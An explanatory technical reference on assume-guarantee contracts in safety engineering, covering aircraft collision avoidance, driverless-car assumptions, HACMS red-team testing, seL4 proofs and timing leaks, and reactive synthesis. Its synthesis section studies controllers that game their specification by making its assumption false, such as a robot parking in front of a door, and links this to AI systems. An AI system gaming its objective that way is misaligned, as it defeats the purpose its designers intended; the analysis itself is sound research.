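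Such a conflict doesn't always lead to a collision. The safe region used above requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas the real system can correct an advisory later. "Do not climb" may be a reasonable first advisory if there is still time to follow it with "descend". Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second kind of region, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near collision. Using this region, they found more unexpected behavior in the table. Some of the remaining conflicts may be there because the designers accepted a little more risk in return for fewer interruptions. Designers can use the comparison to find these cases, but they still have to judge how much risk to accept.

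The 2021 paper treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, which the earlier model did not allow. The definition of a safe region refers to every moment of a flight, so software needs an equivalent set of explicit formulas to evaluate it quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety proof over from one form to the other. The theorem still depends on a safe start and on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

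### Neural networks that pass their tests and still collide

ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table took about 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of the table in a few megabytes. These networks became a standard test for verification tools after Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) analyzed them in *Reluplex*.

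Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' outputs, for example that the network does not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. But this property concerns a single decision. A network that advised a left turn one second and a right turn the next would satisfy it, while the drone flew almost straight into the intruder.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by working backward from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They rounded the networks' inputs to points on a grid to keep the number of situations finite. When the analysis failed to rule out a collision, they made the grid finer, and eventually found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide.

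They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the drone followed each advisory instantly and turned exactly as intended, and that the intruder flew in a straight line. These assumptions favored the networks, so a proof of safety would have covered few real encounters, but they make a counterexample stronger. Any realistic set of assumptions about intruders has to include one that flies straight, so a collision with such an intruder also refutes the guarantee under those assumptions. The result applies to the early prototype networks and doesn't show that the original table or a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

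### How hard the car ahead might brake

Cars have no equivalent of TCAS coordination, so a driverless car has to protect itself against whatever the drivers around it might reasonably do. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in their mathematical models for this purpose in common situations. They include how fast others may be moving, how hard they may accelerate or brake, how quickly they may change direction, and how long they take to respond. The standard doesn't prescribe the values.

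The values determine what the guarantee is worth. Take the braking car from the beginning of this reference, which travels at 20 m/s on a dry road, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It now follows another car at the same speed. If the car ahead brakes at b, and b is at least 6 m/s², the smallest safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v·t + v²/(2·6) − v²/(2b) = 43.3 − 200/b.

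| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | 18 m |
| 10 m/s² | 23 m |
| Stops instantly | 43 m |

Two manufacturers could both follow the standard by stating an assumption about braking, yet choose gaps of 10 m and 23 m. Each could prove, under its own assumption, that its cars never hit the car ahead. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car with the 10 m gap hits it about two seconds later, at a relative speed of 7 m/s (26 km/h). This does not violate the contract, because the car ahead braked harder than the manufacturer assumed.

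A cautious value has drawbacks too. Other drivers tend to move into a large gap, and the car then has to slow down to restore it. Even 10 m/s² doesn't cover everything, because a car that hits a stopped truck stops faster than it could by braking. Developers have to decide which behavior is reasonably foreseeable, and a driver who wants to cause a crash can act outside any such limit.

Stating the value at least lets others check it, which they cannot do if it appears only in the software. A regulator can compare 6 m/s² with recordings of emergency braking, and after a crash an investigator can establish whether the car ahead braked harder than that.

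### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power failure that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at dark intersections, some for long periods, and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

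Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power failure caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

The design thus assumed that remote staff would answer promptly. This assumption easily holds when cars request help at unrelated times. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power failure raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 20 minutes. Each car could have passed every test when tested alone, because the assumption fails only when many cars need help for the same reason.

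A car could not have checked this assumption with its own sensors, but Waymo knew how many cars it operated and how many requests its staff could handle, so it could have calculated what would happen if a large share of the traffic lights went dark. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early operations and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

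The cars stopped when they got no answer, which does protect against driving into cross traffic. Stopping works less well when dozens of cars do it at once, because a blocked intersection can hold up a fire engine. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about local power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. With fewer requests, the same number of staff can support more cars during the next power failure. However, the cars will rely more on their own predictions of whether other drivers at a dark intersection will stop.

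## Adversaries and hardware: the HACMS aircraft and the seL4 kernel

Engineers can use recordings to estimate how hard other drivers brake, because few drivers are trying to cause a crash. An attacker, however, can search for an input that breaks the system. A low probability of failure by chance offers little protection against an attacker, who can repeatedly trigger a fault that would otherwise occur once in a million hours once they know how.

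A security proof therefore needs an assumption about what the attacker can do. This assumption, called an attacker model, lists the attacker's powers, such as sending radio messages or reading the source code. In a contract, the assumption covers every behavior that an attacker with those powers could produce, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. If a real attacker has a power that isn't on the list, such as logging in with a stolen password, the assumption is false and the proof no longer shows that the guarantee holds.

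### The attacker model and what it left out

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) aimed to build vehicle software without the errors that hackers exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an attacker model in which attackers have no physical access to the vehicle but know everything about it, including its design and source code. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them on many vehicles at once. To limit its scope, it also assumed that the hardware was correct.

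The program's aircraft team worked on a small commercial quadcopter, which it renamed the SMACCMCopter, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by team members Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), describes two further assumptions. The first is that an authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. An attacker who takes over such a user's identity therefore gains full control, and the team saw no straightforward remedy.

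The second is that attackers can always jam the radio link or flood it with messages. The team therefore could not promise that commands would reach the aircraft. It proved a weaker guarantee, that the quadcopter eventually acts on every valid command it receives. If the link fails, the aircraft has to switch to a behavior chosen in advance.

Neither account mentions false sensor signals, such as counterfeit GPS. These would matter for the geofencing software that the team added in the last phase to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. The team proved the Little Bird's version functionally correct, but such software can only compare the boundary with the aircraft's calculated position. If a false signal shifted that position by 500 m, the aircraft could leave the area even though its software met its specification.

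### Six weeks with the source code

DARPA hired professional testers to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each of three 18-month phases. In the first round, the testers had six weeks and full access to the documentation and code. They took control of the quadcopter in flight, and they broke into the Little Bird's original software within an hour.

In the first phase, the aircraft team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that rules out common memory errors. The team also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. The testers again had six weeks and could not break in by radio.

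The second phase gave the testers a stronger position. Few manufacturers can replace all the software on a vehicle, so the team left an unverified camera program on the quadcopter, running on Linux. A small verified operating system called seL4 confined Linux to its own partition of the onboard computer. The testers received administrator rights inside that partition and could run any code there. They destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they could not leave the partition or disturb the flight controls.

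The final demonstrations went beyond the original attacker model. One attack on the Little Bird started from a compromised maintenance device plugged into its USB socket, and another from malicious camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it that way. Both failed against the new software. In their final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the testers called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and listed no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components they assessed.

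Six weeks is short compared with the service life of a helicopter, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. But the testers attacked the whole aircraft, including parts that the proofs didn't cover. The unverified parts included the Little Bird's flight computer, which ran a commercial operating system, and most of the tool that generated the final software. The team accepted the commercial operating system because only the mission computer, which ran seL4, could communicate with the flight computer. The flight computer's safety thus depended on a guarantee from another component.

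HACMS became an influential example. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that a US defense authorization act directed the Department of Defense to study the program's methods. The British research agency ARIA later cited HACMS as a precedent for its own work on AI.

### Contracts for radio commands

The aircraft team used AGREE, the contract-checking tool that Collins Aerospace later applied to the taxiing system, to verify how the Little Bird handles commands. Several ground stations can communicate with the helicopter, and each has a level of authority. One station might be allowed to point the camera, while another may also change the route. The helicopter must not act on a message from a station whose level is too low, and it must grant levels only according to its current state and the permissions set before the mission.

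A much simplified version of such a design has three components, each with a contract:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A: decryption | Attackers don't have the keys | Passes on only genuine messages from ground stations |
| B: authority check | Every incoming message is genuine | Passes on only messages whose sender has the required level |
| C: command execution | Every incoming message has passed the authority check | Carries out only the messages it receives |

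The whole system S assumes that attackers don't have the keys, and guarantees that the helicopter acts only on messages from stations with enough authority. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) lists what AGREE has to prove for a system with three components. With A for an assumption, G for a guarantee, and the subscript naming the component, the obligations are:

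A_S ⇒ A_A

A_S ∧ G_A ⇒ A_B

A_S ∧ G_A ∧ G_B ⇒ A_C

A_S ∧ G_A ∧ G_B ∧ G_C ⇒ G_S

These obligations resemble the formulas that Cimatti and colleagues' tool generates, but here each component may rely only on the guarantees of components earlier in the list. This order prevents the circular reasoning that let the two delivery robots collide. If a designer also connected the camera software directly to command execution, the third obligation would fail because a message could reach C without passing the authority check. AGREE would report that case as a counterexample.

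AGREE assumes that the smallest components meet their contracts, so engineers have to show by other means, such as testing or model checking, that the decryption program meets its own. The analysis also assumes that components communicate only through the connections in the architecture model, a restriction that seL4 had to enforce on the mission computer.

### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. It consists of about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers spent about 11 person-years on a proof of some 480,000 lines that this code does what its specification requires. Further proofs cover integrity, meaning that programs cannot change what they have no right to change, and confidentiality, meaning that they cannot learn what they have no right to know.

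The developers publish the assumptions behind these proofs in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Hardware | It works as modeled, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
| Hardware management | The code that manages caches and address translation is correct and doesn't otherwise affect the kernel |
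| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel correctly and leave it in a valid starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers listed every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Direct memory access | No device bypasses the processor and overwrites the kernel |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow |

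Different people would have to check these assumptions. The kernel's developers can review the assembly and boot code, and they proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. Whoever builds a product with seL4 has to verify the drivers of devices that access memory directly. Only the chip's manufacturer can say much about whether the processor matches the model.

The developers argue that such a list is a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. They also write that the last assumption in the table is false. Only the confidentiality proof uses that assumption, so its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

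### The processor flaws of 2018

Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory faster than the main one. Two programs in separate partitions may share a cache without sharing any data. If one program's activity pushes the other's data out of the cache, the second program runs slightly slower. It can measure the delay and infer something about what the first program did. If one bit leaked each time the processor switched between them, and it switched 1,000 times a second, a 256-bit secret key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

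seL4's developers had stated this limit when they proved confidentiality in 2013. They then thought that the best one could expect on ordinary processors was to slow such leaks down. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that showed how much information could escape this way. Spectre exploits the processor's habit of guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. The processor discards the result of a wrong guess, but traces remain in the cache, where an attacker can detect them by timing. Meltdown also let programs on affected processors read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect, and seL4's developers quickly added a workaround.

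The confidentiality proof remained correct because no secret leaks through the channels in its model. In Li and colleagues' terms, the abstract guarantee was true, but the operational guarantee did not follow because the hardware model left out timing. Heiser, one of seL4's developers, labeled the kernel's security proofs "spatial isolation only" in a July 2018 talk, *Stop the Leaks!*

The proofs of functional correctness and integrity don't depend on the omitted timing channel. A timing leak could still have indirectly affected a system like the HACMS quadcopter, because its mission computer ran both the encryption software and the untrusted camera program. If the camera program learned a key through timing, an attacker could use it to pose as an authorized user, and the aircraft would accept the attacker's commands even if it had been proved to reject false messages.

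### Time protection

In April 2018, the group behind seL4 analyzed timing channels on several Intel and ARM processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*. Later that year, Qian Ge and colleagues proposed in *Time Protection* (2018) that an operating system should routinely prevent timing leaks, as it already protects memory.

Their method either divides each shared part of the processor among programs or resets it whenever the kernel switches programs. The kernel can divide a large cache, but it resets caches that are too small to divide. The time a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed. For example, if a switch takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, the next program always starts after 50. The upper limit must be reliable, because a switch that took 60 microseconds would reveal something about the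 previous program.

The method depends on the processor offering suitable instructions. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and ARM processors in Ge's tests had no way to reset many of their internal parts, so some channels could not be closed. The group therefore wants a new contract between hardware and software. The hardware would guarantee that its shared parts can be divided or reset, and the kernel's proof could then assume this. A research processor platform developed with ETH Zürich now has the necessary features.

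The proof that seL4 uses these features correctly is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) describes a change of plan. The original approach added a running record of the memory addresses that the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, which assumed that nothing changed at points where the record did, and more than 685 breakages remained after the first repairs. The new approach is to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. That proof is under way for the abstract model of the kernel, and the group has begun extending it to the C code.

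Other researchers are trying to prove the hardware's side of such contracts. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design leaks through timing only what a stated policy permits. One common policy permits leaks of the memory addresses a program uses but not of the data stored there, so software must not let those addresses depend on secrets. Such a proof turns part of the hardware assumption into a guarantee, but someone still has to show that the manufactured chip matches the design.

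seL4 also has a gap on the side facing ordinary programs. A verified library for seL4 assumes that the kernel's system calls behave as its manual describes. Sison points out that the kernel's proofs establish agreement with a formal specification, and that nobody had yet proved that this specification delivers what the library needs. The group has nearly finished such proofs for a few system calls.

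### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) offer some evidence on how often assumptions at such boundaries are false. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent.

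Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications and testing the programs. Their test software simulated lost and repeated messages, interrupted disk writes and errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
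|---|---|---|
| Connection to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't require that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program as verified if the underlying prover had crashed |

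Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row could make a server crash or hang. One of the specification bugs resembles vacuous satisfaction. A check in a Chapar example program could never fail because the program reached it only if the tested condition was true.

None of the 16 bugs was a protocol bug, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. The proofs probably prevented such bugs. A mistake in verified code can survive only if the specification or the tools have a matching mistake that hides it.

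The same reports also show that such a proof may cover only a small part of a system. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 (about 2%) were in the protocol, 230 were in storage and 160 were in management tools. These counts suggest that a perfect proof of the protocol would have left most of the reported bugs in place. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more features and users.

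The boundary is also less sharp than it appears in the table. In Verdi, a server could crash when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for limited memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug among the 11 in the first row, but it could equally count as a failure of verified code.

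The developers confirmed the problems, though IronFleet's developers did not consider theirs a specification bug. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the proof. This is correct if the contract is only a conditional. If the contract also requires the environment to satisfy the assumption, the design was wrong, because the team had chosen a network protocol that did not satisfy it.

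Some of the clustering at the boundary comes from the study's design. Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their results can't show that those parts are more reliable than the code next to them. Still, most of the bugs came from the boundary code, which was only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its connecting code. An older test of C compilers, described by Fisher and colleagues, fits the same pattern. CompCert, a verified compiler, had bugs only in its unverified front end and its hardware model, and testing found no error in the verified part in six years of processor time.

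On a mailing list for system safety, Faria (2017) emphasized the absence of protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. The study cannot settle that question, and the effort matters, since proving seL4 correct took more than five times as long as designing and writing it. Testing the boundary takes much less effort. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for it that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed these tests after finding the bugs, so we can't tell from this figure how many unknown bugs the tests would catch.

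## Controllers that make their own assumptions false

A program that designs controllers searches through possible behavior, and it may find a controller that meets its contract by making the contract's assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

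### From a formula to a controller

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification, and a program either builds a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. The specification usually has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system satisfies the guarantees".

Engineers write such specifications in linear temporal logic. The formula □p ("always p") means that p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later moment. The formula □◇p means that at every moment, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. For example, □◇open allows a door to stay closed for any finite time but not to close permanently.

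For arbitrary formulas in this logic, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Many engineers therefore use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1":

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇E₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Eₘ) ⇒ (θₛ ∧ □ρₛ ∧ □◇S₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Sₙ)

The left side describes the environment and the right side the system. On each side, θ restricts the starting state, ρ restricts each step, and the remaining terms are goals to reach infinitely often. Logicians call the step rules safety conditions and the goals liveness conditions. Of the two, only a safety condition is broken at an identifiable moment in a run. Phan-Minh and Murray (2019) note in *Contracts of Reactivity* that synthesis for this form takes only cubic time.

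The synthesis program treats the formula as a game. In each round the environment moves, and then the controller responds. The controller wins if the whole run satisfies the formula, and the program looks for a strategy that wins against every environment.

### The robot and the door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that can exploit an assumption about a door. In a simplified version, a robot delivers parts to a storeroom. It enters from a hall through the door and returns through a one-way exit. The door opens toward the hall, and a sensor keeps it shut while anything stands in front of it. The specification is

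(□(robot in front ⇒ door stays closed) ∧ □◇open) ⇒ (□(robot follows its movement rules) ∧ □◇storeroom).

The robot starts in the hall with the door closed. In each round the door moves first.

| State | What the door can do | How the robot can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, door closed | Open or stay closed | If open, enter or wait; if closed, wait or park in front |
| Hall, door open | Close or stay open | The same |
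| In front, door closed | Stay closed | Stay or return to the hall |
| Storeroom, door open | Close or stay open | Return to the hall |

One winning controller keeps the robot in the hall whenever the door is closed and sends it in whenever the door is open. If the door opens infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often.

Another controller also sends the robot in when the door is open, but the first time the door is closed while the robot is in the hall, the controller parks the robot in front of it permanently. The door can then never open again, so □◇open is false and the implication is true. If the door is never closed while the robot is in the hall, the robot keeps delivering. The formula therefore holds in every run, and this controller wins too.

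Nothing in the standard algorithm favors the useful controller. The algorithm works backward from the goal and collects waiting states, in which the robot can either get closer to the storeroom or keep the door closed. When the door is closed, waiting in the hall and parking in front of the door both lead to such a state, so the algorithm ranks them equally. Which one it returns depends on how it is implemented.

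The finished controller passes a check against the formula, because the contract is vacuously satisfied in every run where the robot parks. A check that some environment can meet the assumption also passes, because the door could open regularly if the robot stayed out of its way.

GR(1) tools use a slightly stricter implication, under which the system must obey its step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant every request in the next step. The system assumes that requests keep coming and that no new request comes until it has granted the last one. It could make this assumption false by never granting anything, which would stop the requests. The stricter implication rules this out because the system would break its step rule first. If the system only has to grant each request eventually, it can still refuse forever.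 The stricter implication also allows the parked robot, which breaks no step rule.

Real tools return such controllers. Ehlers and colleagues used the synthesis tool slugs to build a controller for a robot patrolling a grid of 15 × 8 cells, assuming that a moving obstacle would eventually get out of the robot's way. From many positions, the controller steered the robot to trap the obstacle in a corner, where it could no longer move away.

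### Failures by chance and failures the controller causes

A door may also stay shut because its motor jams. Engineers can record how often that happens and decide whether to accept the risk. Those records don't help with the parked robot, because a door that jammed once in 1,000 days before the robot arrived may now stay shut from the first day. Under the formula, a controller wins if the assumption is false, so a search for winning controllers can find ones that make it false.

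A run-time monitor would not help much either. It could not detect a violation of □◇open without a deadline, and if it had one, it would report a fault in the door. The diagnosis rule of Graebener, Incer and Murray would label the robot's contract IDLE and so clear the robot, even though the robot caused the problem.

Several methods address chance failures. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic controller program that must work when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the plain implication allows the program to stop serving planes altogether. They also describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu that requires the system to keep its guarantees if at most k violations of the environment's step rules occur between sufficiently long violation-free periods. The method shows designers which combinations of violations a controller can tolerate, since tolerating more of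 one kind may mean tolerating fewer of another. It covers only environments within these limits and does not count failures of liveness assumptions. The parked robot makes a liveness assumption false while the door obeys every step rule, so the method counts no violation.

*Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) requires a system to recover from a temporary violation of its assumptions with as few errors as possible, and to keep as many guarantees as possible if a liveness assumption fails. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) adds recovery moves and revises the assumptions using the robot's observations. Revision needs care when the robot itself causes the violation, because observations made while it blocks the door would suggest that the door never opens.

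### Assumptions that the system cannot break

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) instead changes the assumption, requiring that some environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. A synthesizer can test this by swapping the roles and looking for a door strategy that satisfies the assumption against every robot. The delivery example has no such strategy, because a robot can park in front of the door.

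The designer could replace the assumption with

□◇(open ∨ robot in front).

The assumption now holds when the robot parks, so the robot still has to deliver. The blocking controller therefore loses, while the waiting controller still wins. But Ehlers and colleagues object that a large specification may need many such exceptions, which are hard to find by hand.

Chatterjee and colleagues automate part of this work for specifications that no controller can satisfy because assumptions are missing. Their algorithm has two steps:

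1. Forbid every environment move after which the specification would be out of reach even if both sides cooperated. The smallest set of forbidden moves that does not restrict the system is unique, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time.
2. Require the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The algorithm therefore starts with all moves and removes one at a time for as long as a controller still exists. The result contains no superfluous move, but a different set might be smaller.

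There may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a controller must either keep a lamp on until Ann calls or keep it off until Ben calls. Assuming that Ann will call is enough to guarantee that the controller can succeed, because it can leave the lamp on. Assuming that Ben will call is also enough. But assuming only that one of them will call is not enough, because the controller has to set the lamp before either of them calls.

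The computed assumption can also be hard to review. For a small specification with requests, grants and cancellations, Chatterjee and colleagues could not write the result as a temporal formula, so they drew it as a state diagram. Someone still has to check whether the real environment satisfies the assumption, since the algorithm derives it only from what the system needs.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes a similar requirement in its definition of an assumption. An agent that makes its assumption false can no longer rely on its model of the world, and it may not have reached its goal. This problem also applies to AI systems that change the world they were modeled in.

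### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Many useful assumptions fail that requirement, because a robot can physically obstruct almost anyone who shares its space. Another approach keeps the assumption and changes which outcomes count as good. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with scores, of which only the order matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Cooperative view |
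|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

The strategy of blocking the door drops from the best score to the worst. In a comparison of 11 approaches, none fully achieved all four aims: to be correct, to do as well as possible after an assumption fails, to keep trying when success is not certain, and to help the environment meet its assumptions.

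Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, add a requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. The parked robot violates this requirement, while the waiting robot satisfies it because the door can always open later.

No extra term in the formula can express this requirement, because a formula is evaluated on one run at a time. If a door never opens while a robot waits in the hall, whether it could have opened depends on the controller's other possible runs.

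Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a fourth nested loop to the standard algorithm, which computes its winning states with three. The new loop requires every waiting state to have a path toward the goal. In the delivery example, where the standard algorithm treats the two moves as equal, the new one chooses the hall because the robot can enter from there as soon as the door opens. From in front of the door, it would first have to drive back.

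They tested this on mazes in which a robot and a moving obstacle must each keep visiting their own goals. In the smallest maze, the standard controller waited until the obstacle had left the lower left corner, then parked the robot there, on one of the obstacle's goals. The standard algorithm returned a blocking controller for all five mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
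|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The blocking controllers are small largely because they avoid the task. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking ineffective, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926. The non-conflicting controller had 6,000.

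Ehlers and colleagues earlier modified the standard algorithm in a similar way. They also removed any system move that leaves the environment without a legal next move; the standard algorithm counts such a move as an immediate win. In a maze of 32 × 32 cells with about two million game positions, synthesis time rose from 28 to 464 seconds and memory use from 205 to 590 megabytes. Neither modification worsens the algorithm's worst-case complexity by the usual measure.

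The stricter requirement can make a problem unsolvable, for example when no controller can stop the environment from trapping itself. Ehlers and colleagues suggest then starting with a standard controller and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a state where one exists. Majumdar and colleagues leave the search for a controller that interferes as little as possible to future work.

A non-conflicting controller may still obstruct a real environment, because non-conflict is defined for an environment that can use any opening it gets. The definition allows a robot to park in front of a door for 999 of every 1,000 steps, even though a real door that needs three clear steps to open would then never open. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must recharge its battery in one corner before going to the other. Their controller may leave open only the direct route,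 which the obstacle cannot take without recharging first.

Controllers can also be compared by the environments in which they reach the goal. A controller is best-effort if no other controller does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The parked robot is not best-effort, because the waiting robot delivers with every door that the parked one does and with others too. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin prove that finding best-effort controllers under assumptions in full temporal logic is as hard as ordinary synthesis, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

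### Contracts with more than one guarantee

*Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) shares Kang and colleagues' aim of keeping a contract useful after its assumption fails. Phan-Minh and Murray illustrate the need for this with a parking garage run by robot valets. The contract assumes, among other things, that each valet works at a certain speed, and it limits how long customers wait. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its valet, the assumption is false, and the contract lets all the other valets abandon their work. A designer could avoid this by assuming slower valets, but would then have to promise longer waits even when nothing goes wrong.

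Their reactive contract replaces the single pair (A, G) with four parts:

- a set of assumptions;
- a set of guarantees;
- the sequences in which the assumptions may change;
- the permitted reactions, which pair each assumption in a sequence with a guarantee.

For the garage, a contract might promise waits of at most 5 minutes while all valets work and 8 minutes after one breaks down. When the first assumption stops holding, the system must immediately switch to the second guarantee. The assumptions must already differ at their first step, so that the system can tell which one applies.

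Phan-Minh and Murray tested the idea in a simulation of two robots on three islands, whose bridges and bridge controls could fail. They combined 72 assumptions with 7 guarantees and checked whether a controller exists for each pair, which took about 40 minutes on a laptop. Their method then reduced the 72 cases to 9. It can also prepare for a failure. For the possible loss of one bridge control, it produced a controller that never lets both robots be on the home island at once.

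A reactive contract keeps some obligation in force after an expected failure, but a controller can still benefit from causing that failure. In the garage, a controller could disable a valet and then satisfy the contract with 8-minute waits, because the definition does not depend on who caused the change. Designers would still need a non-conflictingness requirement or an assumption the controller cannot break. They must also anticipate the failures, and Phan-Minh and Murray leave open how failures spread when several reactive contracts are used together.

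## World models in guaranteed safe AI

The robot that parked in front of the door exploited a single assumption. An AI system that manages a power grid or designs drugs affects its surroundings in many more ways, and its developers understand those surroundings less well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee for such a system, relative to an explicit mathematical description of the world. The paper's 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, who worked on the tests of the taxiing aircraft, and Clark Barrett, who helped analyze the collision-avoidance networks for drones.

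### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Developers check AI models mostly by searching for inputs that make them misbehave, which can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Driving records have a similar limit. A million miles without an accident is evidence of safety under similar conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them.

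Guaranteed safe AI is a family of methods with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The verifier needs a world model because many safety properties concern the effects of a system's outputs on the world. For example, if an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA, a rule that it must never approve a sequence on a given list concerns only its inputs and outputs. But a rule against approving any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen concerns events outside the computer, so the verifier needs a model that connects molecular structure with disease.

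In the formal definition, the world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The specification ψ maps each pair of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999.

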